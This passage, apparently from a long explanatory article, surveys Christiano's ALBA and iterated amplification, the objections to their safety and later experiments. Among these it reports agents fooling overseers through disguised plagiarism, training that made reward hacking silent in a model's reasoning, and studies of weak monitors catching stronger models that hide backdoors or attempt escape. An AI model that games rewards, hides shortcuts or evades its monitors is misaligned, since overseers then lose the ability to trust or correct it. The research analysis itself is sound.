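B(1) never had to take in the whole report at once. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the same approach, using the example of someone who wants to know the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. That person may be able to split the question into parts without reading the document, and then keep splitting the parts until each depends on a few isolated facts.

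A(2) practises on thousands of summaries and learns to give, in one step, roughly the rating that B(1) reaches in 50. It may not check ten claims along the way. Christiano and colleagues expect that the trained agent generally won't follow the procedure that produced its training signal, and may treat the problem as a whole. They see this as an advantage because solving a problem in separate pieces can be very inefficient. But it also makes B(1)'s job harder, since the record of A(2)'s computation may look nothing like B(1)'s list of checks.

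In the next round, B(2) is A(2) working for 50 calls. It could compare summaries of dozens of reports or check a summary of a whole archive. A(3) would learn to do this work in one step.

Oversight takes little compute if the system requests few enough judgments. If each judgment takes k calls to the previous agent, and the system requests a judgment for a fraction p of actions, oversight adds an average of pk calls per action. With k = 50 and p = 1 percent, that is 0.5 calls. Over 10,000 ratings by A(2), B(1) would judge about 100 and make about 5,000 calls to A(1). Since A(1) is smaller than A(2), this would add less than half to the compute needed to run A(2). If B(1) judged every rating, it would add 50 calls per rating.

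Longer chains cost more if the developers keep training the earlier agents while using them as overseers. Each call to A(1) then has a 1 percent chance of going to the human, who would make about 50 judgments for those 10,000 ratings. In a chain of N agents, the calls for each action of A(N) add up to

pk + (pk)² + … + (pk)^(N−1).

With pk = 0.5, the total extra calls per action stay below 1 no matter how long the chain is. If each judgment took 200 calls instead of 50, pk would be 2, and a chain of five agents would need 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 extra calls per action. That would hardly meet Christiano's target of an aligned system nearly as efficient as its unaligned counterpart.

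### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

On 18 October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a loop in which an untrained neural network plays against itself using a search algorithm. The network learns to predict the moves and the winner, which makes the search stronger. The next day, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano called the program "a nice proof-of-concept of a promising alignment strategy".

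For each position s, the network gives a probability p for every move and an estimate v of who will win. The search then tries out 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain that at each point it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

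For each move, Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through it, P is the probability the network first gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that have a high P, but gradually turns to others it has tried less. Its final recommendation, π, gives a high probability to moves it has tried often.

This is amplification, because the search calls the network many times and usually finds much better moves than the network alone. Distillation follows when the program adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

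l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term brings the estimate v closer to the actual result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second brings the network's move probabilities closer to those of the search. The third discourages very large parameters.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games. Its network alone was rated 3,055, almost as high as the 3,144 of the earlier AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion using search. So the network had learned a great deal from the search, but the search still added more than 2,000 points.

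This gap matters for ALBA because AlphaGo Zero still uses search when it plays, whereas ALBA deploys only the fast agent A(N). Christiano's 2017 description is closer to AlphaGo Zero because the amplified system chooses the actions. Its decisions are better, but they require many more calls to the agent.

In Christiano's comparison, AlphaGo Zero's network corresponds to the weak agent and its search to amplification. In both schemes, the fast part learns to match the slow part, which gets better whenever the fast part does. This interested him because training could start from a way to improve a policy, when nobody knew how to write a reward function that captures what people care about. If developers could find an improvement step that kept an agent aligned, they could repeat it to get a powerful aligned agent. He didn't think AlphaGo Zero's search would keep an agent aligned if it were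 used to pursue a simple goal in the real world, but he thought letting an agent "think longer" might.

Researchers call this method expert iteration, in which a slow "expert" that plans ahead trains a fast "apprentice". They still use it, and *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies it to language models. Its success in Go doesn't show that ALBA would work, however, because the rules of Go determine who won, regardless of what the network or the search predicted. If the network overrates a certain kind of position, the search will favor it, the program will lose games, and training will lower the estimate.

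ALBA has nothing like this. Suppose A(1) fails to distinguish "may" from "will". B(1) would then approve a summary claiming that a company will lose money when the report says only that it may. A(2) would learn to approve such summaries too, and no lost game would expose the mistake, so a person would have to notice it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes expert iteration as strengthening an existing training signal, whereas iterated amplification, ALBA's successor, has to build one from scratch.

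Even an outside measure doesn't guarantee that the loop finds the best strategy. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites an argument by Zhou and Riis that programs like AlphaGo Zero can learn to play a game well without mastering it. Their argument applies especially to games such as Nim, where the best move depends on a pattern across the whole position that is hard to discover through self-play.

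In the comments on Christiano's post, one reader suggested that his scheme, like AlphaGo Zero, was anchored to reality, because the chain of consultations eventually reaches someone who has no agent to ask. Another agreed that this was true of the training data, but pointed out that somebody wins every simulated game of Go, even if both players move at random. The agent in Christiano's scheme, this reader said, gets no such signal while it is thinking. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general, and said this was partly why he wanted to run experiments.

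## Does the argument for ALBA's safety hold?

ALBA's mistakes don't show up as lost games, so its safety depends on an argument that every round preserves whatever made the previous agent safe. Christiano gave an inductive argument for this in the ALBA post. An induction shows that something is true at the start of a chain and that each step keeps it true, so it is true of the whole chain.

### The two lemmas

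Christiano wanted to preserve the property of being "aligned at capacity c". He later explained that an agent has this property if it tries to do what people want on every input, and does so with competence c.

An agent can therefore be aligned and still be bad at its job. If Dana's scheduling agent books the wrong room because it misread a floor plan, it may be aligned at a low capacity. A much cleverer agent might book the right room every day but empty her bank account if it found the password. That agent isn't aligned at any capacity, even if it never finds the password, because the definition covers every input.

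Two claims, which Christiano called lemmas, carry the argument from one agent to the next:

- The oversight lemma: if B(n−1) is aligned at a capacity above c(n), then training A(n) on its judgments produces an agent aligned at capacity c(n).
- The bootstrapping lemma: if A(n) is aligned at capacity c(n), then B(n), which is A(n) working for many steps, is aligned at a capacity above c(n+1).

The chain starts with the human, B(0), who presumably tries to do what the human wants and is more capable than the small agent A(1). The oversight lemma then gives an aligned A(1), the bootstrapping lemma an aligned B(1), and so on:

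B(0) → A(1) → B(1) → A(2) → … → A(N).

If both lemmas hold, nobody has to inspect A(N) directly. This is the appeal of the approach, since A(N) may be far too capable for a person to assess.

Christiano didn't prove either lemma, and nobody had a formal definition of trying to do what a user wants, but he had reasons for believing both. If A(n) makes each small choice the way its user would want, including choices about what to read or ask next, a long series of such choices should amount to careful thinking on the user's behalf. And if something smarter than A(n) rewards it for serving the user, A(n) should learn to serve the user as well as its capacity allows.

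The oversight lemma requires the overseer, B(n−1), to be more capable than A(n) wherever A(n) might cheat, which is a much stronger condition than being more capable on average. Treating capacity as a single number hides this difference, because B(n−1) could be better than A(n) at nearly everything and still be worse at spotting one particular trick.

### A flaw that the overseer misses

Christiano thought this was the weakest step in the argument. A(n) looks for the action that B(n−1) will rate highest, and it may find one with a flaw that B(n−1) misses. Carey had the same worry about approval-directed agents, but in ALBA the rater is a machine, and its mistakes pass to every later agent.

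Christiano uses plagiarism to show how an agent can cheat and still pass the check. An overseer asks for an original piece of work, and the agent hands in a lightly disguised copy. Suppose a million stories are in print. A(n) only has to remember one of them and change the names. To detect the copying, B(n−1) would have to compare the result with all million stories. At one call per comparison, that is 20,000 times the 50 calls it had for judging a summary. Even if B(n−1) were a far better writer and critic than A(n), it might still give the copy full marks because the story is good.

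B(n−1) could settle the matter quickly if it had information about where the story came from. Giving it that information is the problem of informed oversight, and the record of A(n)'s computation is meant to provide it.

An ordinary computer program's record might show that a story was copied, because it would include a step that opens a file of published stories. A neural network's record is an enormous list of numbers, in which remembering a story may look much the same as inventing one. In a 2018 exchange with Yudkowsky, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano suggested pairing the agent with a second one that shares its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and explains its actions. Because the two would use the same internal calculations, any information A(n) had computed about the story's source should also be available to the explainer.

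It is still unclear how to train the explainer. B(n−1) would have to reward true explanations over pleasant ones, but it can often recognise a false explanation only if it already knows the truth. Even so, Christiano saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about informed oversight.

### When training reaches the record

Christiano also warned that the record might be optimised to look good. To discourage plagiarism, B(n−1) has to lower the reward whenever the record shows copying. Training then favours anything that brings the reward back up, so A(n) could either stop copying or copy in a way that the record doesn't show.

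Google has published figures that come close to testing this warning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes them from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google wanted to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. It analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, language associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of reward hacks that were silent, meaning that the model took the shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning, rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

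If the number of shortcuts rose in step with those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number missing from the model's reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while the number that appeared there fell from 89 to 80. Counting shortcuts by reading the reasoning would therefore have shown a 10 percent drop, even though the real number rose by about a quarter.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training signal. In that run, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the silence about hacking, though it comes from only two runs.

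A model's written reasoning is less complete than the record Christiano had in mind, because a model can act on a thought that it leaves out. A complete record of a computation includes everything that affected the result, so A(n) could not leave out the copying. But it could still learn to do the copying in a form that B(n−1) doesn't recognise, as the MONA loan agents did with nationality.

Developers could remove this pressure by never letting the record affect the reward, but then B(n−1) would again judge the story alone, and the plagiarised one would pass. As a compromise, they could use the record only to decide whether to keep or discard a finished agent. This would put far less pressure on the record than thousands of small adjustments during training, but it would waste most of what the overseer learns from the record.

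### How errors spread

Even with honest agents and a readable record, small failure rates can grow quickly. Suppose A(1) makes a serious error on one input in a million, an overseer makes 100 calls for each judgment, and a single error spoils the judgment. Suppose also that the errors are independent and that each new agent errs as often as the overseer that trained it. If ε is the error rate of A(1), then B(n) goes wrong with probability

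1 − (1 − ε)^(100^n).

This is about 1 in 10,000 for B(1), about 1 in 100 for B(2), and 63 percent for B(3). Each judgment by B(3) depends, through the earlier rounds, on A(1) being reliable across a million calls. So ALBA could go from a nearly perfect agent to a useless overseer in three rounds.

One of Christiano's remedies, which he later called reliability amplification, was redundancy. An overseer can put each question to several copies of the agent and combine their answers. If three copies vote and each errs independently with probability ε, the majority is wrong with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. With 100 questions per judgment, the error rate of the next agent is then roughly

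300ε².

This is smaller than ε as long as ε is below 1 in 300. If an agent errs once in 1,000 calls, its overseer errs about once in 3,300 judgments and reliability improves from round to round, but if the agent errs once in 100 calls, the overseer errs in about 3 percent of judgments and reliability gets worse. Voting therefore helps only agents that are already quite reliable. It also triples the number of calls, which could turn a chain that needs a modest amount of oversight work into one where that work grows with every agent. Voting suits short answers better than long ones, since two honest summaries of a report will rarely match.

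However, copies of the same network tend to make the same mistakes. If A(1) always reads "may" as "will", a vote among three copies won't correct it. Shared mistakes don't multiply as fast as the calculation suggests, because they all spoil the same judgments, but neither voting nor further training removes them. Random errors multiply quickly on paper, but a new agent trained on thousands of judgments may average out many of them. The 63 percent figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for random errors, and it is little help in estimating the shared mistakes, which the next agent will learn as if they were correct.

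Whether a single error spoils a judgment also depends on the error. In the summary example, a mistake about one of ten claims would shift the rating by about 0.1. An agent that had gone badly wrong could do more damage, for instance by sending the other agents a misleading message.

Christiano proposed two ways to address mistakes that depend on the input. A "red team" would search for situations in which an agent behaves disastrously, so that developers could train the agent on those situations before it met them in use. With "security amplification", he hoped to build an overseer that is harder to trick than the agents inside it. One way is to show each agent only a little information at a time. An agent that reads a short message with pointers can't be tricked by a long, carefully designed text that it never sees in full. However, some ideas may not fit into short messages.

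In 2018 he added that developers might instead prove that an agent won't behave badly, or understand its internals well enough to see why it won't. All of these were research directions, and at least some must succeed before the induction can run for many rounds.

### Can an agent be aligned apart from its capacity?

Armstrong, who had devised the block-pushing example, objected in 2017 to the property that the induction is supposed to preserve. He didn't think it made sense to treat whether an agent is "aligned" and how capable it is as separate questions.

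Suppose a reward function r matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones that people have thought to test. The human trains A(1) on an approximation of r. Each later overseer passes on a better approximation, and the rewards converge to r, which is about the best result people could hope for when they test only the circumstances they think of. Eventually some agent A(n) becomes powerful enough to overwhelm the whole system. Its overseer, B(n−1), does not object because it shares A(n)'s objective. A(n) then pushes the world into circumstances where r no longer matches human happiness, and maximises r there.

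Neither the human's goal nor any agent's goal changed along the way. Armstrong thought one could say that alignment failed at A(n), at A(1) or even at the human, since r was always going to fail outside familiar conditions and only the increase in capacity made that failure matter.

Christiano replied that this wouldn't happen if the agents were really trying to do what people want. If humans can see that maximising r would take away their control, then an agent that makes r its successor's goal is already not trying to do what they want. He accepted that an agent might choose r anyway, because it didn't know how to express "leave people in control", was worse than humans in some important respect, or generalised badly. He regarded these as separate problems to work on, not as proof that the concept is empty.

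Armstrong answered that finding out what people want in every circumstance, including exotic ones, seemed to be the central problem, especially because people are easy to manipulate. He wondered whether assuming an agent that tries to find this out was any easier than assuming the first AI already has the right utility function. Christiano said he didn't know what Armstrong wanted even in mundane circumstances, but could still try his best to help him get it. He thought he could do this even if Armstrong were an alien whose mind had nothing in common with his own.

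This is a good answer to the claim that alignment has no meaning apart from capacity. People distinguish a well-meaning novice from a well-meaning expert without needing a complete list of anyone's values. But it doesn't show that training produces a well-meaning agent. Christiano said that a system might behave well on its training examples and generalise catastrophically elsewhere, and Armstrong replied that this probably summed up his whole objection. Christiano thought the danger would remain even with the correct reward function, so he saw it as part of the general problem of making machine learning reliable. Armstrong disagreed, saying that if the reward function isn't the problem, ALBA looks needlessly complicated.

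Another participant thought Armstrong had misread the scheme. ALBA's overseers are meant to give *better* feedback than the human, because they consider more consequences and spend longer on each decision. Each agent maximises only its next reward, rather than r over the whole future, so all its long-range planning comes from its overseer's judgment. If B(n−1) can't sensibly judge some bizarre situation, A(n) should be incompetent there rather than dangerous. The overseers could still approve a harmful step because the harm only becomes apparent much later, and another commenter considered this the default outcome.

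Armstrong thought ALBA might be good in practice but flawed in principle. Christiano took the opposite view. He considered his schemes purely theoretical and was happy for them not to be practical candidates yet.

### Abilities that don't come from learning

Jessica Taylor, lead author of the 2016 MIRI agenda, made a different objection in 2017, after leaving MIRI. She thought ALBA was seriously incomplete, though she said it had greatly improved her understanding of alignment. She also admired the ambition of Christiano's work, which proposed a strategy rather than a list of questions, as other agendas did.

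ALBA takes a learning algorithm and tries to produce an aligned agent with the same abilities. Taylor pointed out that this works only for abilities that come from learning, by which she meant abilities that feedback can explain. Recognising objects is one, because someone can tell the system whether it was right. Philosophy doesn't qualify, because although people can comment on a philosophical argument, they need some method for judging it, and that method didn't come from the feedback. If a rival built a powerful system mostly out of search or logical reasoning, ALBA could not produce an aligned equivalent.

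Christiano acknowledged the limit but answered that developers could build an entire AI out of learning. He thought this was the most likely possibility at the time, though not a particularly likely one. He also thought search and planning would be straightforward to add, and that security amplification was the main obstacle. Dai said he couldn't see how to add them and asked someone to write the extension down. Christiano had little to suggest for logical reasoning beyond letting an agent run for longer.

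Taylor's second complaint was that ALBA is hard to analyse formally. The oversight lemma is about systems that learn from feedback, which theorists can analyse with tools such as regret. The bootstrapping lemma is about what happens when an agent thinks for a long time. In a person, that is deliberation, which is different from learning, and nobody has a comparable theory of it. So ALBA does not train the kind of agent for which it makes sense to analyse amplification.

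She also distrusted arguments from plausibility. It is plausible that amplification, informed oversight and red teams each work, but people who find something plausible don't usually have a detailed model of why it would be true, and researchers need such a model to prove anything. This objection has some force against the induction, which requires all three to work together. If each had an independent 70 percent chance of working, for example, all three would work only about a third of the time.

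Christiano tried to lower the standard that deliberation has to meet. He argued that an aligned AI has to be competent and help people stay in control while they do their own reflecting, but it doesn't have to reach the conclusions they would reach. He therefore hoped to show only that an agent's thinking could become smarter without starting to optimise for something bad.

Dai asked how anyone could become confident of even that much when the agent contains an opaque learned part. Christiano compared the situation to using a toaster that he had watched a less capable engineer build. If it toasts bread, he seems entitled to use it, even though he has no philosophical theory of how engineers design toasters. He asked whether a relativity textbook by the same engineer would be any different.

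Dai replied that people trust toasters and textbooks because they have long experience with them, but have no such experience with thousands of machine-made steps of thought. A textbook might also contain subtle mistakes that do no harm today because nobody is clever enough to exploit them, and that could change in a world with other very capable AIs. Another participant doubted the format because hearing an argument changes people's minds in ways they can't put into words. An overseer that keeps only what its agents write down loses those changes after every step, and may never reach the conclusions one person would reach by thinking for a month.

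### Do aligned parts make an aligned whole?

Yudkowsky attacked the bootstrapping lemma most directly. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he argues that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned. He borrows the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person in a room who knows only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The room as a whole can hold a conversation in Chinese, although the person understands none of it.

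Searle used the Chinese room story to argue that such a system doesn't understand Chinese. Yudkowsky instead uses it to argue that if the whole can understand something its parts don't, the parts can't apply their good intentions to it. The person in the room can't even express a preference about what the room orders in a restaurant. Kind and honest people could operate the pieces of a computer that is planning something terrible, and their kindness would make no difference because none of them would know the plan.

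Yudkowsky asked Christiano what a large collection of small agents would look like in practice. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody understanding the whole process. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The lives are short because training needs many labelled examples, and developers couldn't collect enough if each one took a person a month.

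Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty by asking how a system of agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation if each agent runs for at most a day, begins knowing only arithmetic, and is bright enough to understand algebra by the evening.

This is a method for training neural networks. For a network with adjustable numbers θ and a loss L(θ), the gradient ∇L gives the slope of the loss in every direction. The Hessian H describes how those slopes change. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, H has a trillion entries, too many to write down. The method never does so. It computes the effect of H on one direction v at a time, for instance with

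Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + δv) − ∇L(θ)) / δ,

where δ is a small number. This takes only two gradients.

Yudkowsky picked the method because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough to use. Thinking of a second derivative as acceleration isn't enough to design an algorithm. He admitted that his choice of method was a little dated, since nobody used it any more. He thought his one-day agents could reach it only by carrying out the steps of some larger intelligence without understanding them. Their alignment would then have no connection to what that intelligence did, and they couldn't tell whether it was using the algorithm for good or ill.

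The larger system might also manipulate the agents it is made of, if they end up running a search for whatever makes them report the highest approval. Yudkowsky expected that a search much smarter than the agents would find ways to do this. He gave the agents an IQ of 90 for the sake of argument, and wasn't sure that a system of them, each living for one day, would ever invent the wheel.

Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out a harmful search, and that amplification fails if they do. But he denied that his argument was "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thought misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures within a system. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such pressures, combine them in ways that make them more capable without introducing those pressures, and repeat.

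This changes what the bootstrapping lemma has to show. Developers would have to check that the *method of combining agents* contains no harmful search, rather than rely on well-intentioned agents to form a well-intentioned system. That check seems feasible for B(1) in the summary example, which splits a text into claims and looks each one up. It seems much harder for a system that invents new mathematics, because invention usually involves trying many ideas and keeping the ones that score well.

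Yudkowsky also doubted that longer thinking must produce good results. He imagined a network that plays Go slightly better if it runs for longer. Someone trains a second network to reproduce the first one's internal state after 100 steps, runs that for another 200, and repeats. If the original stops improving, the copies will stop at the same point, because they get no outside feedback on how well they play. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't think this was a serious problem, since he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each person had only a short time.

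Yudkowsky's more general objection was that Christiano's answer to each difficulty made some other difficulty worse. For example, longer-lived agents would understand more but need more training data, and exact copies of people would be safer but require far more resources. He could not see a version of the scheme in which every part worked at once.

Christiano called these legitimate difficulties and largely agreed with the description of them. He thought most of them would also affect any other approach, including MIRI's more mathematical research, unless its supporters were willing to give up large-scale machine learning. He considered giving it up a serious handicap, which he would accept only if he became quite pessimistic about solving the problems directly.

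Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether people can break difficult thinking into small pieces. Christiano proposed finding simple tasks on which they expected different results, and then running the experiment. The task couldn't be Hessian-free optimisation, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he thought he could find tasks that looked even harder to him.

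## What happened when researchers tried amplification and distillation?

In 2018 Christiano suggested settling his disagreement with Yudkowsky by experiment, but ALBA itself wasn't ready for that. In the notes to his published code, he called the system "theoretical" and said it had "deal-breaking problems", which he had marked in the program. He was sure it wouldn't be aligned if someone ran it with powerful AI. He thought people would eventually either fix the problems or see that ALBA was unworkable.

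One version of the program does run. It replaces the learning algorithm with a "memoizer", which stores what the overseer did in each situation and prompts the overseer in any situation it hasn't seen. A user who starts the program gets a message and types a command, and the program repeats that command if the same message comes up again. Christiano writes that this version will actually work, "but good luck getting it to do anything". A memoizer never generalises, so the overseer has to handle every new situation. A real learning algorithm would handle new situations by itself, which would make ALBA useful but also let it go wrong.

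### From ALBA to iterated distillation and amplification

By March 2017 Christiano saw ALBA as one implementation of a more general strategy of alternating amplification and distillation, which he cared about much more. He thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that the strategy could eventually produce aligned agents as good as the best model-free reinforcement learning. He had also started to prioritize a practical implementation over the remaining conceptual problems. The name "iterated distillation and amplification", or IDA, comes from someone else's summary of the scheme.

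IDA usually keeps a person in every round. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a human who answers a question with access to a model M. In the simplest version, developers train M to imitate Amp(M). This improves M, which in turn improves Amp(M), and the training continues.

This version also merges ALBA's chain of agents into a single agent that keeps learning while it helps to produce its own training signal. Developers no longer have to train N separate agents, but the circularity that ALBA was designed to avoid comes back. Christiano warned that the agent might manipulate its reward, which would then favour more manipulation. Developers could prevent this by sometimes consulting an older copy of the agent or having the human judge alone. Merging the agents also makes it harder to ensure that the agent's abilities grow slowly.

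### Five puzzles, 2018

Christiano and colleagues tried the merged version on five algorithmic puzzles. In one of them, a rule σ moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the agent X has to find where item x ends up after k moves, written σ^k(x). The decomposer H, which plays the human's part, knows only how to halve the problem:

σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x)) and σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x))).

To find where an item goes after ten moves, H asks X where it goes after five, then where an item in that new position goes after five more. X answers randomly at first, but H can work out two or three moves without X by looking up single moves, which always gives the right answer. X learns to copy those results, so H can use X's answers to work out four to seven moves, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. After training, X answers directly, whereas following the halving rule all the way down for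 63 moves would take 63 lookups.

The other puzzles involve evaluating chains of variable definitions, adding up a function over a pattern of inputs, finding the distance between two points in a network, and finding the label attached to a group of connected points.

A second model, H′, learns to imitate how H splits questions, then works with X to produce most of the training data. Because H′ does this work, the system consulted H only between 6,000 and 24,000 times across the five puzzles, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples with correct answers. X learned the puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation.

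Errors passed from one level to the next. X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on harder questions than X was on easier ones, because it needed several right answers in a row. But the errors didn't compound, and training was stable without any outside reward. This mattered because Christiano had worried that IDA would be less stable than AlphaGo Zero.

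The experiments test ALBA's loop of amplification and distillation with most of the dangers removed. In OpenAI's plain-language account of the method, people break larger tasks into pieces, but in the experiments a hand-written program did this, and it never split a question badly. X also learned by copying answers rather than by seeking a high rating, so its training did not reward it for finding answers that would fool its overseer. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results "don't shed any light" on whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

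They did argue that people can probably split hard questions into easier ones. Their example is comparing two designs for a city's transit system, which a person could split into questions about cost, usefulness and risk, and then into questions about particular routes or groups of passengers. The split doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of X working together do 10 percent better than one, X can still learn from them. This makes the requirement much easier to meet, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection that some ideas may be impossible to split into small pieces.

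### Whole books, 2021

Three years later, an OpenAI team that Christiano and Jan Leike managed tried decomposition on ordinary language, with real people. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise entire novels, although it could read only about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once.

A fixed algorithm divided the book into sections, and the model summarised each one. The algorithm then joined several summaries at a time for the model to summarise again, until one summary was left. If each pass shortens the text tenfold, a novel of 100,000 words shrinks to 10,000, then 1,000, then 100. People wrote sample summaries for the model to copy and later chose the better of two attempts. The team used those choices to train a reward model, which predicts what people prefer, and then trained GPT-3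 to score well on it. Each summary was a separate episode, and no reward passed from one to another, the same restriction that ALBA and MONA impose.

The people giving feedback didn't have to read the book, because they could judge each summary against the short text it was based on. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

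For the final test they took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a site for readers, and paid two people to read each one, write a summary and rate the model's summaries from 1 to 7. The largest model got a 6 for just over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15 percent. People sometimes gave the human summaries the same scores, but on average the model's were much worse, and many of them read like a list of events.

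Some of the mistakes came from the decomposition. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. People judging the next level up would compare the new summary with the earlier one, so they would have no reason to mark the engagement as a mistake. Mystery novels pose a similar problem, because a detail that matters at the end may look too trivial to keep in a summary of chapter two.

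Ratings for whole books were also lower than for any of the separate steps, because errors accumulated. Models trained only on the first dozen or so sections and the summary that combined them did about as well as models trained on all levels, and the last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. One likely reason is that retraining changes the model's lower-level summaries, so at higher levels it receives text unlike its training data. ALBA would face the same problem whenever a new agent replaced an old one.

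This is a much more realistic test of amplification than the 2018 puzzles, but people still judged the work at every level, and the model did not determine how tasks were split. Wu and colleagues also left out the final distillation, which would have trained one model to go straight from a book to its summary. That step would have required a model that could process far more text at once. It would also have removed one of the method's advantages, which is that a person can often trace a doubtful claim in the final summary down through the levels to the original page.

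### Weak supervisors, 2023

ALBA needs each overseer to be more capable than the agent it trains. In OpenAI's next major experiment, reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the supervisor is weaker than the model it trains, as people would be if they tried to supervise a superhuman model.

They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then compared the large model with an identical one trained on correct answers. Their measure is the "performance gap recovered":

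PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the score of the large model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, the PGR is 50 percent. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 0.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by how much depended on the task:

- On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap.
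- On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40 percent when the supervisor was only slightly smaller, and almost nothing when it was very small.
- On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered about 10 percent and hardly ever more than 20.

The last task is the closest to judging behaviour on a user's behalf, and it went worst.

Burns and colleagues also tested bootstrapping directly. They put two models of intermediate size between the smallest and the largest, and each model labelled examples for the next, instead of the smallest supervising the largest. This clearly helped on chess, where large jumps in model size had failed. It helped only a little on the language questions and not at all on predicting preferences, where larger jumps had not been much worse than small ones. So several small jumps can work better than one large jump, as Christiano expected, but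 only if the size of the jump was the problem.

This chain leaves out amplification, since each model labels examples in one go, without extra time, helpers or a record of how the student reached its answer. Burns and colleagues think the improvement comes mainly from pretraining instead. The large model has already learned a lot about the task, so the weak labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. In support of this, adding a training term that reinforces the student's own confident answers raised the typical PGR on language questions from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent for the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

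Later work has mostly developed this explanation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60 percent accuracy can reach 75 percent by learning from a teacher with 70 percent, and seeks an explanation in how much their knowledge differs. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a simplified network mathematically and assumes that the strong model learned the relevant concepts in pretraining.

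If that is right, the 2023 results may be too optimistic about superhuman models. Pretraining data contains a great deal of human work on language questions and chess, but no examples of superhuman work. Burns and colleagues point this out, and add that future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgments, including errors, so they may be more likely than these students to copy their supervisors' mistakes. These students already did so to some extent. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, although the larger students copied fewer mistakes.

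### Can a weaker model catch a stronger one?

Unlike these experiments, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) included deliberate deception. Language models of different strengths played games both as a "Guard", the overseer, and as a "Houdini", which tries to get past the Guard. In Mafia, villagers have to find the player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it.

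Every model gets an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen in a chain like ALBA's, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes trusted and checks the next. They multiplied the probabilities of success at each step, because one failure ruins the chain. For a final model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and with the best number of steps, the chance of success was 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. A judge who guesses wins half of all debates, so even the best result, for Debate, is barely better than chance. The chance of success falls further for stronger final models.

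The formula also implies that bootstrapping in small steps helps only if the overseer starts with an advantage over an equally able opponent. If overseeing and evading are equally hard for equally able models, one jump of 400 points succeeds 9 percent of the time, while two jumps of 200 succeed 24 percent of the time each, or 6 percent together. If the overseer has a 400-point advantage, one jump of 400 succeeds half the time, while two jumps of 200 succeed 76 percent of the time each, or 58 percent together.

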